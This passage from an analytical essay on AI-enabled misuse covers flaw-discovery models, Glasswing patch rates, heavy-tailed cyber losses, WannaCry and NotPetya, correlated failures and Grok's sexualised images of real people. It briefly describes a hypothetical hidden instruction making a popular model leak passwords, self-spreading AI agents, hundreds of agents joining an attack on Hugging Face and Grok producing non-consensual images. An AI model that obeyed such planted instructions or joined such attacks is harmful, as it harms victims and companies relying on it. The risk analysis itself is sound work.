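flaws that the defender has missed. If both sides find 10 flaws out of 100, they will rarely find the same ones, and the attacker has nine to use. At 50 each he has 25, which is the most he can have. After that the defender begins to run out of flaws to find, and when both have found all 100 the attacker has none. More searching helps the attacker first and the defender later.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider relaxing each assumption and think the basic pattern would still hold.

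In 2026, a more important assumption of the model is that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, as if every user installed a perfect patch that day. If only a share r of the defender's discoveries lead to a patch that users install in time, the attacker has A × (1 − rD/N) usable flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if r = 100% | Usable flaws if r = 80% | Usable flaws if r = 50% |
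|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 70 | 21 | 31 | 46 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If r is 50% or less, the attacker never stops gaining. So whether AI discovery ends up helping defenders depends on how much they repair.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so they could search their own software for flaws. Within about a month and a half, Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with a weaker model two versions earlier.

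Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations in June. By August, business customers could run the successor model, Mythos 5, on code they owned. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model their own instructions, which makes it harder to use for developing an attack (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

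OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Daybreak, with one tier for reviewing and repairing code and another for authorised research on attacks, according to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*.

Defenders lose their head start when attackers get a comparable model. If open-weight models lag by their usual amount, that would happen between October 2026 and April 2027.

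### Most of the findings are still unrepaired

Anthropic also searches open-source projects for flaws itself and reports what it finds. These are the totals on its public dashboard as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
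| Flaws reported to maintainers, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have patched | 629 |

Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the gap between that count and the figure of 629 to different definitions of a fix. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The 629, which is the better measure of repair, includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied.

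Even the 12% figure probably understates how much maintainers will eventually fix. Anthropic's ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in the eight weeks to 2 November, so many maintainers have had much less than 90 days to patch. Projects have an average of six to seven unpatched reports each. Serious flaws have taken an average of two weeks to patch, and at that rate the average project could clear its backlog in about three months if no new reports arrived.

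But plenty more is likely to arrive, since roughly 28,000 candidate flaws are still waiting. Researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale, according to *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Many reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess. According to an analysis cited by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. In October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was getting so many. People must now post them publicly, where attackers can read them too.

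In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each ledger entry so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered its records, but they can't judge whether a flaw matters until Anthropic reveals it.

Other projects suggest that repair rates can be much higher. Cornelißen's own group reported 120 flaws to 15 projects after checking each one, and the projects have fixed 80%. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. Companies repairing their own code used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So r could be above 80% for a well-staffed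 company whose software updates itself, but it is still far below half for open-source projects as a whole.

### Are the flaws running out?

An eventual win for defenders also depends on the number of flaws being finite. Mozilla's Bobby Holley argues that it is. Rescorla accepts that this may be true eventually but expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term. He also thinks Firefox is a poor guide to other software, because Mozilla had early access to the model.

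Firefox gives some reason to doubt that defenders are close to finding every flaw. A team that had searched with one model found over ten times as many flaws with the next, so a program that looks clean may still have flaws that the current model can't find. New code also adds flaws, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a prediction that AI will lead to more products, and more complex ones, for defenders to protect. If developers add 100 flaws a month and defenders remove 80, the total grows by 20 a month, however good the search is.

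Rescorla discusses having AI rewrite old programs in languages that rule out certain kinds of mistake, which could remove flaws without anyone finding them one by one. Developers used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to such a language in under two weeks. But that much new code is hard to review, and Rescorla considers it an open question whether large rewrites make software safer.

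Attackers and defenders also increasingly use similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this helps defenders, because fewer flaws remain that only attackers know. Rescorla disagrees, because an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it before the patch is ready. Garfinkel and Dafoe are right if patches come quickly, but at present Rescorla's argument is stronger. Anthropic's ledger already lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find it.

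So far, there is little sign that attackers are using the flaws AI has found. VulnCheck has seen attackers exploit two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and 14 of the 1,061 it credits to AI tools in general. The rate for AI tools in general is 1.3%, similar to the rate for all flaws. These figures are reassuring about flaws that defenders found and published, but they don't cover any that attackers have found with AI and kept to themselves.

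### HAWK, a flaw found before anyone depended on it

The best time to find a flaw is before anyone uses the product. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or a program. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when, in July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

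Nobody had to install anything, so the repair was complete at once. If manufacturers had already built HAWK into cars and payment terminals, replacing it could have taken years. A government or a rich criminal group could have afforded the same search, and would have had good reason to keep the result secret until HAWK was in wide use. Testing new standards with the strongest available models before adopting them therefore looks well worth the money.

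### What hurried repair costs

Patches sometimes break things, so careful organisations test them first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and that two weeks of testing cuts this to 0.2%. Testing then saves $18,000 on average. If attackers have a 0.2% chance of using the flaw during those two weeks, and a break-in costs $5 million, waiting costs an average of $10,000 and testing is worthwhile. If faster attackers raise that chance to 0.6%, waiting costs $30,000. The company should then install the patch untested and accept more outages, so faster attackers can cost it money even if they never attack it.

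Rushed patching may have caused one of the outages of November 2026. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But the director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The other four outages should not be attributed to patching without similar evidence.

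### Who falls behind

A phone or a browser can install a patch overnight, but much of the equipment that people depend on most can't.

- Hospitals run scanners and monitors that they can't restart whenever they like, and they may have to wait for a device's manufacturer to approve a patch. Rescorla puts hospitals, power, water and transport among the first places to fix, and notes that many critical systems are short of money and staff.
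- Small firms often have nobody whose job is security. They benefit most from software that updates itself and least from a list of flaws.
- Factories and utilities keep machines for decades. Some can install updates only when the plant stops for maintenance.
- Abandoned software has no maintainer to receive a report, so r is zero, and a better search only helps attackers.

Even large companies miss some intrusions. Kutscher describes spies who break into routers and similar devices that can't run ordinary security software. One of the spies' programs went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, but many companies keep their logs for only 90.

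These are also the systems that, in Manheim's account, have been protected mainly by attackers' lack of interest. Anthropic gave its head start first to organisations that maintain important software. A hospital benefits from its suppliers' repairs only after it installs them.

### How much faster would attacks have to become?

The table gives a rough estimate of how patching speed affects the time the average machine stays exposed after attacks begin. It compares the median patching time in Verizon's study, 43 days, with a median of 11 days, and assumes that half of the machines still unpatched are patched in each 43- or 11-day period.

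| Attacks begin | Machines exposed that day | Average days exposed, 43-day median | Average days exposed, 11-day median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch | 36% | 22 | Less than 1 |
| 30 days after | 62% | 38 | 2 |
| On the day of the patch | 100% | 62 | 16 |
| 7 days before | 100% | 69 | 23 |

Moving from Mandiant's 2018 average to its 2025 average triples the exposure. Organisations would have to patch about four times as fast to return to the old level, but they have been slowing down. Real patching is less regular than this calculation assumes, and the two figures come from different sets of flaws, so only the rough size of the change is meaningful.

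Attackers have already made most of the possible gain from attacking sooner, because the share of machines exposed can't exceed 100%. Starting another week earlier would add only seven days to the 69 days of exposure. It would be much more dangerous if they exploited more of the flaws. In the first half of 2026 they began exploiting fewer than three new ones a day. If AI made exploits so easy to produce that the ratio of exploited to published flaws rose from 1.4% to 14%, there would be about 27 a day, and patching the right few first would no longer work.

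Barriers other than patching could offset some of the rise in usable flaws. A second login check, or a network divided so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, works even when a patch is late. If such a barrier stops nine out of ten intruders, it offsets a tenfold rise in usable flaws, as long as attackers can't get around it the same way each time. Without such barriers, a hospital that takes 43 days to patch would have more than a thousand newly exploited flaws to sort through before it had patched the first, though only some would be in software it uses.

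## Rare attacks that cause very large losses

The restraints described so far mostly reduce the number of attacks or the profit from an average one. We can't infer from them how bad the worst attack could be. If a few events cause most of the damage, decades of tolerable losses can come before a far larger loss.

Statisticians call such a pattern a heavy tail. Its simplest form, for losses above a minimum m, is

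P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a

The number a measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare if a is 2, but only five times as rare if a is 0.7.

When a is greater than 1, the average loss is a × m/(a − 1). When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because each tenfold range of loss sizes adds at least as much to the average as the range below it. In that case, the average of past losses tends to keep rising as more attacks happen, even if attackers and defenders stay the same.

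In n attacks, about one should cost more than m × n^(1/a), so the largest loss is typically about that size. The table sets the minimum loss, m, at $1 million.

| Number of attacks | Typical largest loss if a = 2 | Typical largest loss if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.2 million | $27 million |
| 100 | $10 million | $720 million |
| 1,000 | $32 million | $19 billion |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $520 billion |

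Even if AI only made attacks more common, it could make the worst one much worse. With a = 0.7, ten times as many attacks make the typical largest one about 27 times bigger. Yet half of all attacks cost less than $2.7 million, and there is an 85% chance that none of 100 attacks would cost more than $10 billion.

### How heavy is the tail?

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) examined 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008 in which organisations, mostly American, lost personal records. For losses of more than about 70,000 records, it estimated the tail exponent *a* at 0.7, give or take 0.1. It found similar patterns in companies, universities, government bodies and medical organisations. At that value of *a*, the total number of records lost grows by a factor of about 2.7 when the period doubles, even if incidents become no more frequent.

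Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, studied 2,253 American data breaches from 2005 to 2015 and found no growth in their size or frequency. Yearly totals varied so much that people saw trends where there were none. After correction for one overstated breach, one security company's figures implied that exposed records had risen by 282% in a year. In simulations with no trend, a rise that large happened in 17.6% of years.

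Edwards and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution fitted the breach sizes best. It also has a heavy tail, but its average is finite because the probability of very large losses eventually falls fast enough. But they say its tail can't be distinguished from the one Maillart and Sornette found. The two formulas give similar estimates except for breaches much larger than any seen so far, where there are no data to choose between them.

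Both studies measure the size of a breach in records rather than money. According to a cost formula that Edwards and colleagues quote, a breach with ten times as many records costs about 5.7 times as much. Applying this formula to Maillart and Sornette's result raises *a* from 0.7 to about 0.92. The range is roughly 0.8 to 1.05, so the average cost could be finite or infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies of cyber losses that estimate *a* to be between 0.6 and 0.7.

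Most individual losses are small. In a 2024 report for the International Monetary Fund, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues put a firm's median reported loss at $0.4 million. They estimated that the largest loss in a country would reach $2.5 billion about once in ten years, up from about $0.5 billion based on 2017 figures. The theft from Binance in October 2026 was two and a half times the $2.5 billion estimate. It shows how quickly a new event can exceed the range of the old data, although one theft doesn't refute the estimate, which covers each country separately.

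### Estimates of an extreme event

Insurers worry most about events that hit many customers at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. It ranked the events by number of victims, because claims don't show the full economic loss, and estimated *a* at 0.74.

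The researchers put the cost of the 2023 MOVEit theft, the largest event in their data, at up to $2 billion. Under their model, an event 100 times as large, costing $200 billion, should happen about once in 206 years. But the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years, so the true interval could be several times shorter or longer. Also under the model, an event ten times the size of MOVEit should happen only once in 28 years, yet the researchers count nine since 1998. They reply that most of the damage came early in that period.

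In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) lists 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, and 82% of that total dates from 1998 to 2004. The two worst were the email worms SoBig and MyDoom, at about $73 billion each. Johansmeyer concludes that the danger has declined as the internet has matured.

That conclusion depends on weak numbers. Many of the early estimates come from mi2g, a firm that other experts accused of spreading fear. If losses up to 2004 were really a tenth of the estimates, they would average about $4 billion a year, against $3 billion a year since, and most of the decline would disappear. But exaggerated early losses would also mean that the worst events so far were smaller than listed. Henderson and colleagues thank Johansmeyer for his guidance, so their paper isn't independent support for his view.

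Scenario studies disagree even more. Henderson and colleagues cite one that examined six extreme attacks and estimated losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated in 2023 that an attack on the global financial system could cost $3.5 trillion over five years, about 3% of one year's world GDP. These estimates depend mostly on assumptions about what goes wrong and for how long.

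Society could absorb even a $200 billion loss. Henderson and colleagues count two natural disasters in the last 20 years that cost more. Insurers might not be able to cover a larger cyber loss, though. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that the reinsurer's research institute considers extreme accumulations of cyber losses too large for private companies to bear.

### What cuts the tail off

No real loss can be infinite. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches grew with the size of the organisation, presumably because an organisation can lose only the records it holds. Similarly, an attack on a piece of software can reach only the machines that run that software, and a thief can take only what the victim owns.

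When the tail is heavy, the average loss depends strongly on the cap. With a = 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1 million, a cap of $1 billion gives an average loss of $24 million. A cap of $1 trillion gives an average of $208 million, although 99% of attacks cost less than $1 billion in both cases. We therefore can't work out the average from past losses unless we also know where the cap is.

The cap on losses from an attack that stops people working depends on how much work stops and for how long. The United States produces about $85 billion of goods and services a day. Stopping a tenth of that for a week would cost about $60 billion, though businesses would make up some of it later. Stopping half of it for a month would cost about $1.3 trillion.

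Fast repair is therefore the most useful limit on losses. Johansmeyer argues that cyber damage is easier to reverse than storm damage, because after a storm crews have to reach and repair tens of thousands of separate sites. In *Lights Out* (2025), he finds that blackouts caused by cyberattacks have been milder and easier to fix than people feared. When hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Repair would take much longer if an attack destroyed large transformers or deleted the backups along with the data.

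People also become more careful as harm grows. Henderson and colleagues compare this to epidemics, in which the public takes more precautions as deaths rise, and models that ignored this predicted too many Covid infections. But such caution reduces the damage from an attack only if people are warned beforehand.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two attacks in 2017 show how much luck and design can limit the damage. WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May, was ransomware that spread by itself. It broke into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software, encrypted the files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. The method it used to break in, EternalBlue, came from tools stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

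WannaCry infected up to 10,000 computers an hour and caused about $4 billion in losses, according to a case study by Columbia University's school of public affairs (SIPA, 2022). It reached 150 countries, according to Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The attackers collected only about $140,000, so their income did not reflect the scale of the damage.

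WannaCry stopped spreading so soon largely by accident. Before encrypting anything, the program tried to contact a meaningless web address, and it shut itself down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw the address in the code and registered it the same day to track infections, not knowing that this would halt them. A version without that check could have kept spreading until people had patched or disconnected their computers.

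NotPetya followed in June. Hackers working for Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Like the earlier attack, NotPetya used EternalBlue, but it could also collect passwords from an infected computer's memory and use them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could expose a whole network of patched ones. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying didn't bring the files back.

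The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Johansmeyer prefers this figure to the estimates in a RAND study, which ranged from $3 billion to $57 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million. The six best-known corporate victims together lost about $2.3 billion, so most of the estimated damage fell on others.

A cyberattack can cause losses at companies that were never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption from one attack spread to customers of the companies hit, which amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

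NotPetya's design also limited its reach. It spread mainly inside the networks it entered and did not search the whole internet for victims as WannaCry did, so it mostly hit companies with some connection to Ukraine. Other companies switched off their computers when they heard about the attack. Maersk was lucky too. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, NotPetya wiped every online copy of the data that controlled access to Maersk's network, but a power cut had taken one server in Ghana offline and saved the copy there. Maersk rebuilt its systems in about ten days.

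### One supplier, one faulty update

An attack on a single company can cause widespread damage without spreading. In February 2024 an ALPHV affiliate used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare's network through a remote-access page that had no second login check. Change handled about 15 billion American healthcare transactions a year, including insurance claims and prescriptions. When it disconnected its systems, pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance and hospitals across the country couldn't get paid.

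Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid the $22 million ransom that ALPHV's leaders then kept, but the disruption continued. UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, roughly 140 times the ransom. Johansmeyer's list uses an April 2024 forecast of $1.6 billion. Neither figure covers what hospitals and pharmacies lost.

The attackers used ordinary methods and wanted the usual profits. The same break-in at a small clinic would have been a routine ransomware case. The damage was so large because thousands of organisations depended on one company and couldn't quickly replace it.

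Five months later, a shared fault caused widespread damage without any attacker. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to restart many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Johansmeyer puts the loss at $1.7 billion, while another firm estimated $5.4 billion. That is about $200 to $640 per computer, for a fault that destroyed no data and had a known fix within hours. An attacker who controlled such an update could delete files instead. If the attack reached ten times as many computers and each cost five times as much to restore, the loss would be $85 billion to $270 billion. The multipliers are invented, but the calculation shows that a $200 billion event wouldn't require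 an entirely new kind of failure.

### Why losses arrive together

Suppose that each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. If the break-ins are independent, about ten companies suffer one in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never do. Now suppose instead that they all depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of failing and taking all 1,000 down. The average is still ten companies a year, but there is an 82% chance that none go down in 20 years.

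An average therefore can't show whether losses are correlated. Losses become correlated through shared software, shared suppliers, code that spreads by itself, and attackers who act everywhere at the same time. AI could affect each of these causes differently.

**Shared software.** AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and it may also create new ones. If thousands of programmers ask the same model for code and it makes the same mistake for all of them, many companies could end up with the same flaw. But cheaper programming could lead companies to write more of their own software, so that a single flaw would affect fewer of them. It is still unclear which effect will be larger.

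AI clearly adds to the risk from shared suppliers because so many companies now rely on a few models. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL lists an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four ways AI could cause losses. Companies should be able to recover from an outage alone, as long as staff can still do the work themselves or switch to another model.

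It would be worse if agents kept working but did the wrong thing. Suppose someone finds a hidden instruction that makes a popular model send passwords to a stranger. The same text on a web page could work against every company whose agents use that model and read the page. The provider of a hosted model could block the instruction for all its customers at once, so dependence on one company can also speed up repair. Users of an open-weight model would each have to fix their own copy.

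Banks are a particular worry because they depend on each other as well as on the same technology. In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the US arm of the Chinese bank ICBC temporarily disrupted trading in US government debt. Barbosa and colleagues noted in 2024 that no cyber incident had yet threatened the financial system as a whole. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers approved exercises simulating AI attacks on banks, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026).

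**Self-spreading code.** A conventional worm carries a fixed set of methods, so it can't enter machines that are protected against them. An AI agent could look for a different way into each network. If each method works on 5% of machines, five unrelated methods would together work on about 23%. But capable models are too large to run on most of the computers a worm would infect, so the worm would have to contact a model running elsewhere, and defenders could try to cut that connection. This protection will weaken as smaller models improve, or if attackers take over servers that can run large ones.

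**Simultaneous action.** AI probably makes the biggest difference to how many targets can be attacked at once. Ransomware groups have mostly attacked companies one by one because each attack takes skilled labour. CL0P's mass thefts were an exception, but they depended on a flaw in one product. With enough agents, one person could break into many unrelated companies, wait, then lock all their files on the same day. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face show that AI systems can already work together in the hundreds, though they had only one target.

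Because repair crews are scarce, the same number of attacks, carried out with the same skill, can cause much larger losses if they all come at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has enough specialists to help 100 companies at a time, that each repair takes two weeks and that each company loses $1 million for every week it is down. A thousand attacks spread evenly over a year cost $2 billion. If all thousand come on the same day, the average company waits nine weeks before its repair starts, and the total rises to $11 billion.

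AI could shorten that queue by helping companies restore their own systems, but only if they have clean backups and the AI service is working. A company that uses the same AI provider for daily work and recovery could lose both.

### How much the record can rule out

By Johansmeyer's figures, no cyber event has cost $200 billion in the 28 years since 1998. If the annual chance of such an event had stayed constant, this record would rule out a chance above about 10%, at 95% confidence. But the record is too short to distinguish a one-in-20-year event from the one-in-206-year event that Henderson and colleagues estimate. An event with a one-in-20 chance each year would still have a 24% probability of not occurring in 28 years.

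The older years are also less useful as evidence because conditions have changed. Automatic updates have made a repeat of the early worms less likely, but reliance on a few suppliers has grown, and AI is now changing how many targets one attacker can handle. There are still too few years of data with capable AI agents to replace the older evidence.

The record of past losses is most useful where there are other reasons to expect a limit on losses. A scam can't take more than its victim can pay, and a million separate scams don't stop banks from operating, so past losses are a reasonable guide to the worst single case, even though the total can grow. They are also some guide to attacks on shared software that leave the data intact, because companies have recovered from several of these, usually within days or weeks.

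The markets in spam, botnets and ransomware are a poor guide to an attack that hits many essential services at once and destroys their backups. WannaCry and NotPetya each came close to doing part of this, and chance helped to contain both. Limits on such an attack have to come from engineering, for example backups that an intruder can't reach, updates that go to a few machines first, and hospitals that can work for several weeks without their main supplier.

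## Attackers who do not want money

Some of the restraints on spam and ransomware work only because the attackers need a profit. A spammer stops when his messages cost more than they earn. An extortionist has to collect his money, convince victims that he keeps his promises and leave them solvent enough to pay. These restraints don't stop a man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend, or a government that wants to shut down an enemy's ports.

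Other limits apply whatever the attacker wants. He still needs skill and, for some attacks, materials that are hard to get. Defenders may catch him before he attacks, or may already have fixed the flaw he planned to use.

Cost also matters to attackers who do not want money, because it limits how many attempts they can make. Suppose a group has $100,000 and each attempt costs $1,000. It can make 100 attempts even if it earns nothing from them. If AI cuts the cost to $100, it can make 1,000. Competition for victims' money would eventually make further attempts unprofitable for criminals, but a group that wants to cause damage can continue until it runs out of money or targets.

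| Attacker | What can still prevent the attack | What has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| People who make sexual images of others | Lack of an easy tool, account bans, prosecution | Low earnings |
| States | Detection, repair, fear of retaliation | Cost, shortage of skills, threat of arrest |
| Ideological groups | Lack of skill or materials, detection, arrest | Low earnings and, for some members, fear of punishment |
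| AI agents acting without a criminal customer | Containment, detection, repair | Blocked payments, threat of arrest |

### Sexual images of real people

Making sexual images with AI is an endemic form of misuse, although many of the people who do it earn nothing. The images can cause victims severe and lasting harm, but this harm is spread across a great many separate cases.

The suppliers of the tools often do want money, so payment companies can put pressure on them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how people used to make these images in four steps. They found a tool (often a specialised website or app), obtained a picture of the target, made the fake in private and posted it elsewhere. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok combined these steps. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered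 picture publicly.

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company runs both X and Grok, shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. It estimates that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. By comparison, the fake-pornography site Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

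Other counts used different definitions but found abuse on a similar scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of images as sexualised, including pictures of men and children. From this it estimated a total of about three million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them showing children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images it examined. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in a one-day count, close to the 8,300 an hour implied by the figure of 1.8 million.

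X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X said that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. The separate Grok app still undressed people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Fontana and colleagues then sampled Grok's public conversations from 19 February to 27 March. In 1,526 of the 50,041 conversations where Grok had made an image, or about 3%, they confirmed that someone had asked for a sexual image of a real person and got one. This figure isn't directly comparable with the January estimates, which counted what the pictures showed rather than what users had requested. But the difference in definitions could explain the whole drop from 41% to 3% only if more than nine-tenths of the images counted in January fell outside the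 later definition. That seems unlikely, because Fontana and colleagues also counted requests to put someone in a bikini or a sexualised costume.

The surge came from publicity, since Grok could already edit pictures before Musk's post. Publicity had such a large effect because anyone with an X account could try the feature immediately. Fading interest may explain some of the later fall, but the drop after X began charging suggests that even a small obstacle deterred many users. Hughes and colleagues use Grok to illustrate harm that a public model makes possible "out of the box", without a skilled person having to adapt it. Restricting easy access should reduce this kind of harm much more than harm that requires such skill.

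X could have reduced the remaining abuse by banning people sooner. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had banned each user after their first case in the sample, 687 cases, or 45%, would not have happened, assuming the users didn't return under other names. The reduction could be larger, because the sample misses many repeat requests.

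Removing images after publication works less well. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test on X in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got similar images removed quickly. Grok is also only one source of these images, and Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says the problem on X extends well beyond it.

### Why capability doesn't predict attacks

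A model's ability to help with an attack doesn't tell us whether anyone will use it for one. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the question into three stages:

1. Plausibility: can the system do the harmful task at all? Testers try to make it succeed once.
2. Performance: how well, how reliably and how cheaply does it do the task, compared with other tools?
3. Observed use: who actually uses it this way, for what and how often?

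Evidence from one stage can't replace evidence from another. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to suggest four germs that might cause a pandemic. This showed that such misuse was plausible. But as Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise didn't compare chatbots with an ordinary web search, so it couldn't show that chatbots make an attack easier.

Experts also guess wrong about who will misuse a technology. In the 1980s, American officials worried that if encryption code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing. Goldstein and Sastry imagine a similar surprise with AI, in which testers check whether a model can design a chemical weapon while terrorists use it to plan the time and place of an ordinary attack.

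A group that wants to kill people can already use guns, vehicles or explosives, which are simple and fairly reliable. AI would change its choice only if it made a more destructive weapon almost as reliable.

States have the money and staff that small groups lack, and their hackers rarely face arrest. The Chinese group that used Claude Code in 2025 apparently wanted information, and NotPetya destroyed files that no payment could recover. But a government has territory and an economy that its enemies can attack in retaliation. That threat restrains states in peacetime, though it may fail in a war or if the government expects to escape blame. A government may also want to keep a good method secret until a war.

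Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of Claude that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance and biology. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that the people involved ranged from sellers of spyware to "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored propagandists. So attackers without a profit motive already use AI, although Anthropic can't observe those who use other models.

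Goldstein and Sastry warn that this kind of evidence goes out of date, since people who ignored one generation of tools may adopt the next. It is also most useful for common misuse. When a type of attack is attempted only once in twenty years, researchers have to rely on the first two stages.

### Biological attacks

A biological attack is the strongest counterexample to the prediction that AI misuse will stay manageable. A contagious germ can harm far more people than the attacker could reach directly, and deaths can't be reversed. Society may also get little practice in handling such attacks before a very bad one.

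There have been few serious attempts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and money, but its biological attacks failed. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Attempts are so rare that a quiet period is weak evidence of safety, as it is for the largest cyberattacks. If AI doubled the chance of a major attack from 1% to 2% a year, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing none in ten years. Spam filters improve because they process millions of messages a day, but nobody can improve defences against deliberate pandemics this way.

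### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

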